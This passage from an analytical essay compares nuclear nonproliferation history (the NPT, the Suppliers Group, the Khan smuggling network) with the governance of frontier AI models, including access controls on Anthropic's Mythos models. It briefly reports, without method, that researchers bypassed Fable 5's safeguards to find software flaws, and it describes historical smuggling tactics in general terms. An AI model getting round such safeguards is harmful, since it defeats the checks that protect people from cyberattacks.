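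The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts both accounts. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he points out that in the late 1950s the United States chose to share some nuclear weapons within NATO instead of working with Moscow to stop their spread. He thinks the main change came when Soviet missiles could reach American cities. A war that an ally started might now destroy the United States, so control over allied weapons became urgent. Nuti argues that Moscow's chief worry was always West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against" that country and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension.

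Nuti's version fits the 1963 talks better, because Khrushchev played down the Chinese bomb and his ambassador wanted to talk about the NATO force. But Nuti's version changes Coe and Vaynman's argument less than it seems to, because the benefit of arming allies had fallen whether they had become disobedient or nuclear war had become more frightening.

Other accounts focus on the non-nuclear states. Kaplow (2014) describes a bargain in which states show restraint in exchange for the same restraint by others, and watch the regime's record to judge whether the bargain is still worthwhile. On this view, a treaty can unravel without any quarrel between the great powers if enough members conclude that cheating goes unpunished.

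It is uncertain how much of this applies to the United States and China. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the forum, notes that Coe and Vaynman designed their model for a regime run by two superpowers, and asks whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. On AI, China's interest in spreading its open models suggests that *b* may still be high for China.

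### India's test and the suppliers' group

India, which had refused to sign the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research, with heavy water from the United States. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe blames suppliers, who had competed to sell nuclear technology since the 1950s. By the 1970s, other countries looked likely to follow India's example.

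In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, a major seller that was not then a party to the NPT. Under guidelines published in 1978, members would sell items on an agreed list only if the buyer accepted inspections and promised not to use them for nuclear explosives. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

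The rules are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export licences. To the extent that they work, it is because a member that turns down a dangerous customer need not worry that another member will sell to it instead. Buyers could still look for firms and middlemen outside the controls, as Pakistan's smuggling network did.

According to Nuti, the Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because West Germany had by then accepted the treaty and partly because a nuclear India might balance China. Moscow was willing to tighten the rules for nuclear suppliers but not to punish a useful friend, which counts against a simple version of the collusion theory. This also suggests that supplier controls may be the easiest part of nonproliferation for rivals to agree on, since the controls don't single out any country and apply before a buyer has done anything.

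### The Kalahari test site

The two governments soon faced a more urgent case in South Africa. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site there, and asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent the emergence of a new nuclear state (National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023)). The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that a Soviet satellite had found the site in the Kalahari Desert about a week before Brezhnev sent a similar letter to the British prime minister on August 8. South Africa had drilled two 750-foot-deep shafts there.

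Washington first replied that it had no evidence of a South African weapons programme and asked for details. American reconnaissance then confirmed the Soviet find. According to the Telegraph, the Americans may already have had similar pictures. Relations were poor, so it mattered that Carter could check Brezhnev's claim with American satellites rather than take his word for it. Moscow was making public accusations while it sent private messages. A State Department cable, *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), records that the Soviet news agency TASS was accusing the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop a bomb.

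The pressure on South Africa came mainly from its Western suppliers. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, a memorandum of August 13, Farley (1977) proposed asking France, the dominant supplier to South Africa's nuclear power programme, to join a demand to inspect the site. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Farley thought South Africa would very likely refuse. He was prepared to let it dismantle the site without admitting the site's purpose if it also joined the NPT and opened its other plants to inspectors. He also suggested an emergency meeting of the suppliers' group.

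Britain, France and West Germany joined the diplomatic effort. *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, the New Zealand agency NZPA's summary of a New York Times report, says Moscow took no direct part because it had no relations with South Africa. Washington asked South Africa for assurances that it had no nuclear explosives and would not develop any, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would never test one. On August 26 the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) told its embassies to say there would be no nuclear testing "of any kind" in the country.

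The pressure stopped the test, but South Africa continued its weapons programme. On August 22, Carter's national security adviser had already passed on an intelligence assessment that South Africa planned to continue the programme and eventually test a weapon (Brzezinski, 1977, *Information Items*). South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports on CIA documents that also attributed a suspected nuclear explosion off the South African coast in 1979 to South Africa, though the origin of the flash detected there remains in dispute.

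This was an easy case for Moscow, which had no alliance or trade with South Africa to lose and could embarrass the West whatever happened. The United States and France had more at stake because they were the two main nuclear suppliers. Still, Brezhnev could have simply denounced South Africa in public, and White House officials told the New York Times they were impressed that he wrote privately instead. They also said that the two governments, which had thousands of warheads pointed at each other, had been cooperating closely against the spread of nuclear weapons for almost three years.

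### How much the treaty achieved

As of 2025, nearly every country belongs to the treaty, and few countries have built nuclear weapons since it opened for signature.

| | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Parties, by the UN's count | 191 | Includes North Korea, whose status is disputed |
| States that never joined | 4 | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan |
| Announced withdrawals | 1 | North Korea, in 2003 |
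| States that first built nuclear weapons after 1968 | 4 | India, Pakistan, South Africa, North Korea |
| Of these, states that gave them up | 1 | South Africa |

Israel is not in the fourth row because it had probably built its first nuclear weapons by 1968. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine had them in 2025.

Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline, however, because nobody knows how many countries would have gone ahead without a treaty. India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside it when they built their weapons. Membership may have restrained the others, or the countries most determined to have a bomb may have declined to join. Sweden had worked on nuclear weapons since the 1940s but had largely abandoned the idea before it signed. Earlier statistical studies found little effect from the treaty, while Coe and Vaynman conclude that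 the regime reduced proliferation substantially.

The treaty probably deserves some, but not most, of the credit for how few states have built nuclear weapons. It gave states already inclined to go without them a way to check that others were doing the same. American protection also made a bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan, and the cost and difficulty of building one put off many others. Inspection had limits too. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared.

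The superpowers' cooperation has weakened, though no single quarrel ended it. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) called the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim", though not permanently so. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect Washington to "pay more" for any new nonproliferation deal. Some American experts now question the goal of nonproliferation itself. According to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026), the idea of letting allies acquire nuclear weapons was marginal in 2016 and is now openly discussed. Dalton (2026) calls it "wishful thinking" that having the bomb would solve those allies' security problems. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the experts who question nonproliferation believe that the benefit of arming friends has risen again. If enough governments agreed with them, the rivals would no longer share an interest in keeping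 nuclear weapons from other states, even if they trusted each other completely.

### Nuclear material and AI models as things to control

The NPT and the suppliers' group could restrict nuclear weapons because a bomb needs scarce material, and making that material takes equipment that few can supply and plants that are hard to hide. Several similar constraints apply to training a frontier AI model, but almost none apply to using a model that someone else has trained.

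| | Nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model | Using a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes, for now | Not once the weights are public |
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Large numbers of advanced chips | A modest number of chips, which users can rent |
| Visible plants | Usually | Large data centres, but not what runs in them | No |
| Something to inspect | Quantities of material | Chips and records of their use | Accounts on hosted models, but not private copies |

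The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is probably that models can be copied. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a rough threshold for one bomb. Inspectors can weigh material to check whether any is missing, and a country that gives some away has less for itself. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and the thief could make more copies for almost nothing.

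Enriching uranium also remains a major industrial effort more than eighty years after the first bomb, so a list of export-controlled nuclear technology can stay useful for decades. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would go out of date much faster, because open models trail the most advanced ones by only months.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its size, power supply and cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are training a model that is good at cyberattacks or answering customers' questions. The shafts and test tower in the Kalahari were much easier to interpret, because they had few innocent uses. A comparable warning about AI would need evidence from inside the company or tests of the model, and a developer could give inspectors a weaker model than its best.

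Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, because a model that repairs software can often attack it with the same weights. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, well short of what a practical bomb requires. Because of that gap, the NPT could promise civilian technology in Article IV while inspectors watched for higher enrichment. The gap was never a complete barrier, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can enrich uranium further.

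Hosted models come closest to what Article IV offered. A third state could use a capable model for medicine, business or defence against hackers without holding the weights, much as a country can run a reactor on imported fuel without owning an enrichment plant. But a supplier able to cut off terrorists could also do so to governments it dislikes, so third states would probably want some guarantee of continued access.

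## Sharing dangerous technology with allies and client states

The Soviet Union, France and China, which the NPT allowed to keep their nuclear arsenals, each helped another country towards a bomb. The United States twice overlooked a weapons programme because it wanted the friendship of the country running it.

### Help and toleration, 1957 to 1990

In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb, technical data and help with the plants that make bomb material. Khrushchev had just survived an attempt by colleagues to remove him, and he wanted Mao Zedong's support at a meeting of the world's communist parties that November. The two leaders soon fell out, partly because Mao seemed unworried by the prospect of nuclear war. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not deliver the sample bomb, citing its test-ban talks with the West, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers.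 Chinese engineers finished the uranium enrichment plant that the advisers had left incomplete at Lanzhou, and it produced the uranium for China's 1964 nuclear test.

France helped Israel because they shared an enemy in Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who supported the rebels France was fighting in Algeria and led Israel's most powerful neighbour. In 1957, a year after French, British and Israeli forces had attacked Egypt together, France agreed to supply a reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert. French firms also helped build an underground plant there to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, wanted the French government to stop helping, but French companies finished the work.

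American scientists visited Dimona several times in the 1960s, at Washington's insistence, but never found the plutonium plant. In September 1969 President Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding. No record of their conversation is public, but historians such as Avner Cohen have pieced together the likely terms. Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one, and Washington would end the visits and stop pressing Israel to join the NPT, which the United States had signed in 1968.

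China's help to Pakistan went further than the Soviet or French aid, if the account of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, is right. China and Pakistan had both fought wars with India, which had shown in 1974 that it could make a bomb. A 1983 State Department paper concluded that China was helping Pakistan to produce bomb material and possibly to design a weapon. In his account, which the *Washington Post* published in 2009, Khan wrote that China had supplied a bomb design and 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two bombs. Khan had reasons to spread the blame for his own later sales of nuclear technology, and China has never acknowledged the transfer.

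President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 under laws against financing countries that pursued nuclear weapons, because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a six-year waiver of these laws, and President Ronald Reagan's administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid and agreed to sell it F-16 fighter aircraft.

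The Pressler amendment of 1985 allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did so every year through 1989. In 1987 American agents arrested a man who was trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's enrichment programme. Reagan decided that the case triggered another ban on aid, and he waived that ban as well.

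Bush refused to certify Pakistan in October 1990, twenty months after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and most aid stopped. The timing suggests that Washington enforced its rules once it no longer needed Pakistan. But officials had also justified the aid by claiming that it gave them influence over the programme, and American intelligence believed that Pakistan had taken further steps towards a finished weapon in 1990. Pakistan already had most of what it needed by then, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

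### Why suppliers help

Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) tries to explain when a government will give what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. The term covers help with designing or building a weapon, transfers of significant amounts of bomb-grade material, and help with a plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium, but not ordinary power reactors.

Kroenig observes that a new nuclear state threatens some countries more than others. Countries able to invade it lose the most, because they can no longer coerce it safely, while countries that could never have invaded it lose little and may welcome a constraint on a shared enemy. Kroenig therefore expects a government to help another state acquire nuclear weapons when it cannot project military power over that state and the two have a common enemy. He also expects help to be more likely from a government that does not depend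 on a superpower for protection, since superpowers can threaten almost every country and so oppose nearly all proliferation.

To test this, he compared pairs of possible suppliers and recipients for each year from 1951 to 2000. He found fourteen cases of sensitive assistance, and a statistical analysis supported all three expectations. Commercial motives explained much less. The United States, which had the greatest ability to project power, was not among the suppliers.

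French help to Israel and Chinese help to Pakistan fit the theory well. Soviet help to China doesn't, because the Soviet army could have fought a major war on Chinese territory. Fourteen cases are very few for a statistical test, so reading two or three of them differently could change the result. Three of the fourteen are Pakistani transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Pakistan's government has always insisted that Khan made those sales on his own.

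Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller offer a different explanation in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). They argue that a great power has to give its followers reasons to stay, and has to give more when a rival is trying to win them over. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and his government later offered research reactors and training under the name Atoms for Peace. In January 1955 Moscow announced a similar programme for China and several Eastern European countries. This account explains the Soviet case better, because Khrushchev shared nuclear technology in return for Mao's political support, even though a Chinese bomb might one day threaten the Soviet Union.

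Kroenig expects the strongest states to be the most reluctant suppliers, while Colgan and Miller expect them to be generous when they compete with each other. Both can be right because they mostly explain different exports. Superpowers could hand out research reactors freely as long as they did not export the more dangerous technology for enrichment and plutonium extraction.

An inequality combines the two ideas. Let *r* be what a supplier gains when the recipient ties down a rival, *c* the recipient loyalty it gains, and *d* the freedom of action it loses because it can no longer coerce the recipient. The supplier benefits from sharing the technology when *r* + *c* > *d*. For France and Israel, *d* was close to zero. For the Soviet Union and China, *d* was large, but for a couple of years Khrushchev evidently thought *c* was larger than *d*.

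### How one exception makes the next one easier

Rivals that have agreed to a common rule still have to weigh whether to share the technology with each friendly state. India's exemption from the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the clearest example. In 1992 the group's members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a state not recognised as a nuclear power only if it opened all its nuclear plants to inspectors. India could not meet that condition and keep its nuclear weapons.

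President George W. Bush wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. After heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India on September 6, 2008. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The group decides by consensus, so the exemption went through only after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand dropped their resistance.

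Supporters, including IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. They also warned that other members would want exceptions for their own friends.

China sold Pakistan more reactors without waiting for an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had joined the group in 2004, shortly after signing a contract to build a second power reactor at Chashma. In 2010 it confirmed that it would supply two more there, arguing that an agreement made before it joined covered them. It later supplied two much larger reactors at Karachi and then a fifth at Chashma. The United States objected to the sales without success. All these reactors are open to inspectors, so they are not a direct route to a bomb, but Pakistan's other plants are closed to inspection, as are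 India's military ones.

The Indian exemption cannot fully explain China's reactor sales to Pakistan, which began in the early 1990s. But it made later sales harder to oppose, because the United States had just argued that a friendly country with a good enough reason should get an exception.

In the client example from the previous section, a power tempted to arm its client holds back only so that its rival will too. Once the rival makes an exception, the power no longer has a reason to hold back.

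### Competing to export AI

The United States and China are now offering AI to other countries, much as the United States and the Soviet Union offered reactors in the 1950s. The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. One of its aims is to reduce "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

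An American company must lead each group of suppliers, and the rules presume that at least 51 percent of the hardware's value will come from the United States. A group cannot include companies or open-weight models from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. A proposal is generally stronger if the buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Approved groups may get diplomatic support, help in finding government finance and faster review of export licences. By early July companies had submitted 78 applications and the government had not yet announced its choices, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

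On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No major Western democracy joined (Roytburg). The organisation will be based in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, according to Caixin Global (2026), although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as an answer to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide.

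Colgan and Miller's theory fits this contest well. Each government is offering benefits to countries that might otherwise turn to its rival, so *c* is high on both sides. Most of these benefits, such as software for schools or hospitals, are as ordinary as a research reactor.

A supplier that wants to keep the dangerous part of a technology at home, as the superpowers did with uranium enrichment, would have to offer its most capable AI models only from its own servers. The American programme does not require this, and it also allows open-weight models from acceptable developers. The United States could not take those models back if a buyer passed them on.

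The programme could also help keep attackers out. Applicants must describe how they will secure their systems, and officials consider who will use them and for what. Beijing could attach similar conditions to the AI it shares through WAICO. If both governments did so, they would compete for clients but refuse the same dangerous users.

### Who may use Mythos

Both governments are promoting AI that they are happy for others to have. Anthropic's Mythos models are a harder case because they are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first shared them only with selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had comparable tools. Access then changed several times within three months.

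| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they meet its security requirements |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards | Mythos 5: a few Glasswing partners; Fable 5: the public |
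| June 12 | The US government restricts both new models | Nobody |
| June 26 | The government exempts certain "trusted partners" | Mythos 5: approved US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Fable 5: the public, from July 1; Mythos 5: approved US organisations, with talks about others |

The partners Anthropic added in June came from countries friendly to the United States, including France, Japan, South Korea and India, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. No Chinese institution took part, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access, as Brookings reports.

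The order of June 12 treated allies no better than rivals, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the two new models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department had never controlled an AI model itself or treated remote use of one as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had said in published opinions that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

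The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but if its account was right, the order briefly denied American allies a capability they could have got from a Chinese supplier.

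Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and Commerce withdrew the order. In return, Anthropic promised to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on future releases, while Commerce reserved the right to reimpose controls (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The controls on Mythos 5 formally ended on June 30, but in mid-July only approved American users had the model, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for partners abroad. A company can therefore need official consent to share a model even when no licence rule is in force.

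### Protection or advantage

Anthropic presents selective access as a way to protect the public. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people, and reports that the first group had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. When a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in China. Refusing access to Chinese institutions is also easy to justify on security grounds, since a model that finds flaws for a bank could find them for an intelligence service.

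The countries chosen nonetheless look like a bloc. Glasswing does not help protect software that only Chinese companies use, and American agencies could in principle exploit flaws that Chinese defenders have had no chance to find. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington. Chinese officials could conclude that China needs its own equivalent of Mythos even if they do not believe Anthropic meant to harm them.

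At least one Chinese company seems to have drawn that conclusion. DeepSeek had never taken outside money until it raised $7.4 billion within about two months of Mythos Preview's announcement. Three people familiar with its chief executive's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa that Mythos had prompted the change. But the model's abilities might have alarmed DeepSeek even if Chinese institutions had been allowed to use it, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic expected many other companies to reach the model's level within 6 to 12 months.

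Early access to Mythos probably gives defenders more time, but choosing those defenders by country probably also gives excluded countries a reason to catch up sooner. Chinese developers have usually released their models' weights. If one of them matched Mythos and released the weights, the effort to keep those capabilities from terrorists and criminals would fail for every country.

Third states have noticed the pattern. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reports. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, also listed cyberattacks by non-state actors among the dangers AI is making worse, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a "handful of companies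 or capitals" deciding them.

Pakistan benefited from Chinese help and American waivers, so it has its own interest in criticizing exclusion. But its complaint suggests a practical way to test whether exclusion protects the public or preserves an advantage. Pakistan has more than 240 million people, and an attack on its electricity grid could easily affect 100 million of them, the figure Anthropic cites for most of its new partners. Reports of the expansion name India but not Pakistan. If the aim is to protect the public, the company that runs Pakistan's grid should be able to qualify by meeting the same security requirements as an Indian company.

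## The Khan nuclear smuggling network

Individuals as well as governments have shared nuclear technology. From the 1980s until 2003, Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment work, and a loose group of engineers and traders sold it to countries that nuclear export controls were supposed to stop from getting it. They bought many of the parts from companies in countries that had agreed to those controls.

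### From Almelo to Kahuta

Khan, a metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm was a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that used gas centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier isotope moves outwards, which leaves more uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them.

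Security around Khan was poor. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 the plant's operator gave him documents on two advanced German centrifuges to translate, and he had 16 days of unsupervised access to them. By then he had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, after India's nuclear test to offer his services. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

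The supplier contacts were probably as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not yet make most of the parts itself. A physicist at its embassy in Belgium was already buying from Urenco's suppliers. Khan's plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough for a bomb.

### From buyer to seller

Around that time Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also moving to a faster centrifuge, which left him with a surplus of the older model. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* puts his first major sale, to Iran, in 1987. In 1990 he offered his services to Iraq, whose officials suspected a trap because Pakistan was an American ally.

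Libya became the biggest customer. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan first offered it centrifuges in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official thought the project was beyond the country's means. The two sides had made a deal by 1991, but a UN embargo interrupted it, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told inspectors that they had seen and received some of that equipment, so the network apparently sold Iran part of Libya's undelivered order. Libya resumed contact in 1995 and ordered 5,000 of the newer centrifuges in 2000. It later raised the order to 10,000, which Albright and Hinderstein estimated could make enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year.

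| Customer | Dates | What the network supplied or offered | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987–1995 | Designs, parts and about 500 older centrifuges | About $3 million for one shipment |
| Iraq | 1990 | Offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment | None known |
| North Korea | About 1997–2003 | Centrifuge designs, a few sample machines, lists of suppliers | Possibly missile technology |
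| Libya | 1991–2003 | 20 older centrifuges and parts for 200 more, 2 newer ones, some of the parts for 10,000 more, a bomb design | Over $100 million |

The North Korean entry is the least certain. Pakistan's government has maintained that those transfers ended in 2001, and little is known about when they began.

### How the business worked

Each of the newer centrifuges had around 100 different parts, so Libya's order came to about a million parts. The network gave each workshop only a few kinds of part to make. Inspectors could easily have recognised a single factory that made them all. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, one in South Africa built equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges, and one in Malaysia made stationary aluminium parts. The IAEA lists 13 countries with companies that made or shipped goods for Libya.

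A workshop typically imported metal and machine tools, made parts and sent them to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, a buyer's declaration of who will use the goods and for what. A front company in Dubai then repackaged the parts for Libya. Dubai's free zone was useful because officials there checked very little of what passed through.

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an unusually detailed account of how one of these workshops operated. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir told the police he had arranged a shipment of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and the Iranians had paid in cash, delivered in two briefcases. In 2001 he offered an order for parts to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a company of about 30 people in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. He said the parts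 were for the oil and gas industry.

The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. (Laufer gives $13 million, probably by mistaking ringgit for dollars.) Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to set up the machines and choose the materials. On Tinner's advice, SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades that required no export licence. Tinner took back the drawings for each part as soon as the staff finished it, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and nobody at the factory found this odd.

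SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Tahir loaded some of the parts onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China, bound for Libya. According to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, American and British intelligence agents knew about the cargo and informed Germany, and an American warship escorted the BBC China to port after the shipping company was contacted. On October 4, 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers holding wooden boxes that still had SCOPE's logo on them.

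Even Malaysia's nuclear regulators could not confirm from police photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making and that the company had broken no Malaysian law. The finding was politically convenient because the prime minister's son owned the company, as Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested* notes. But Albright and Hinderstein also thought that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the scheme.

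The seizure stopped only part of the delivery. SCOPE made about 15 percent of the components meant for Libya. A container of Turkish-made parts on the same ship reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves. They had renounced their weapons programme in December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States that began before the seizure.

### Why supplier controls failed

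Export control lists cover particular goods, and most of what the network bought was either not on a list or had innocent uses. A buyer can also order something just below the specification that requires a licence. SCOPE's parts looked suspicious only to someone who knew about the rest of the order. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should adopt "catch-all" rules, which let a government block an unlisted item if it might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

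Licensing also stopped at each country's border. A German official could ask about a sale to Singapore but had no say over what a Malaysian factory did with the metal afterwards. Membership of the suppliers' group sometimes made this worse. South Africa and Turkey were members, so companies there could buy from other members with almost no check on the final use. Members told each other which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, so nobody could add up the approved sales and notice a pattern.

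Intelligence services watched Khan for decades. Dutch agents began monitoring him soon after he started work in 1972, and American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, to see what he would do. According to Laufer, Western agencies still missed his change from importer to exporter in the mid-1980s. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, but waited three more years before the BBC China operation. Waiting can be reasonable, since an early arrest exposes informants and may catch only one member. In this case the delay was harmful, because Libya received its bomb design during it, in late 2001 or early 2002.

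Pakistan also protected Khan. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors gave up because they could not serve him one in Pakistan. Washington rarely pressed the matter. In the 1980s it was waiving its own laws to keep Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and after 2001 it wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Even after Khan's arrest in 2004, Pakistan did not let the IAEA question him directly. By 2007 only a few of the 40 people identified as his associates were in prison, according to an AFP report on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

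### How much Pakistan's government knew

In a televised confession on February 4, 2004, Khan backed his government's claim that he had acted alone, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. In 2008 Khan told the *Guardian* that the confession "was not of [his] own free will", as Arms Control Today's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports. He also claimed that Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, knew about an exchange of enrichment technology for North Korean missiles, a claim Karamat denies.

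The evidence of Pakistani state involvement varies by customer. Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times and travelled with military personnel from his laboratory. The missile technology he brought back went into a Pakistani missile, so the state had something to gain. In the summer of 2001 American satellites observed a Pakistani cargo plane loading missile parts outside Pyongyang, although there is no hard evidence that Pakistan exchanged nuclear technology for them. At least one senior officer probably knew what Khan was offering.

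The Libyan sales look more like private business. The money went to Khan and his partners, who had most of the parts made outside Pakistan. According to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008), Pakistani officials were "genuinely shocked" when an IAEA official told them in about 2006 that Swiss investigators had found what seemed to be Pakistani warhead designs on smugglers' computers. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn read Albright and Hinderstein's earlier study as support for Islamabad, because it describes an international smuggling ring. But the study also blames successive Pakistani governments for denying everything and obstructing investigations.

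Musharraf forced Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001 and later admitted that suspicions about his sales were a critical reason. Deliveries to Libya continued for more than two years after that. Whatever earlier governments knew, Musharraf's government had enough information by 2001 to investigate, but it did not stop the trade.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) on May 31, 2003. Participating states promise to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods. In *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, Nikitin (2018) traces the initiative partly to an embarrassment in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship and found North Korean missiles bound for Yemen, but had to let the ship go because they had no legal basis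 to seize the missiles.

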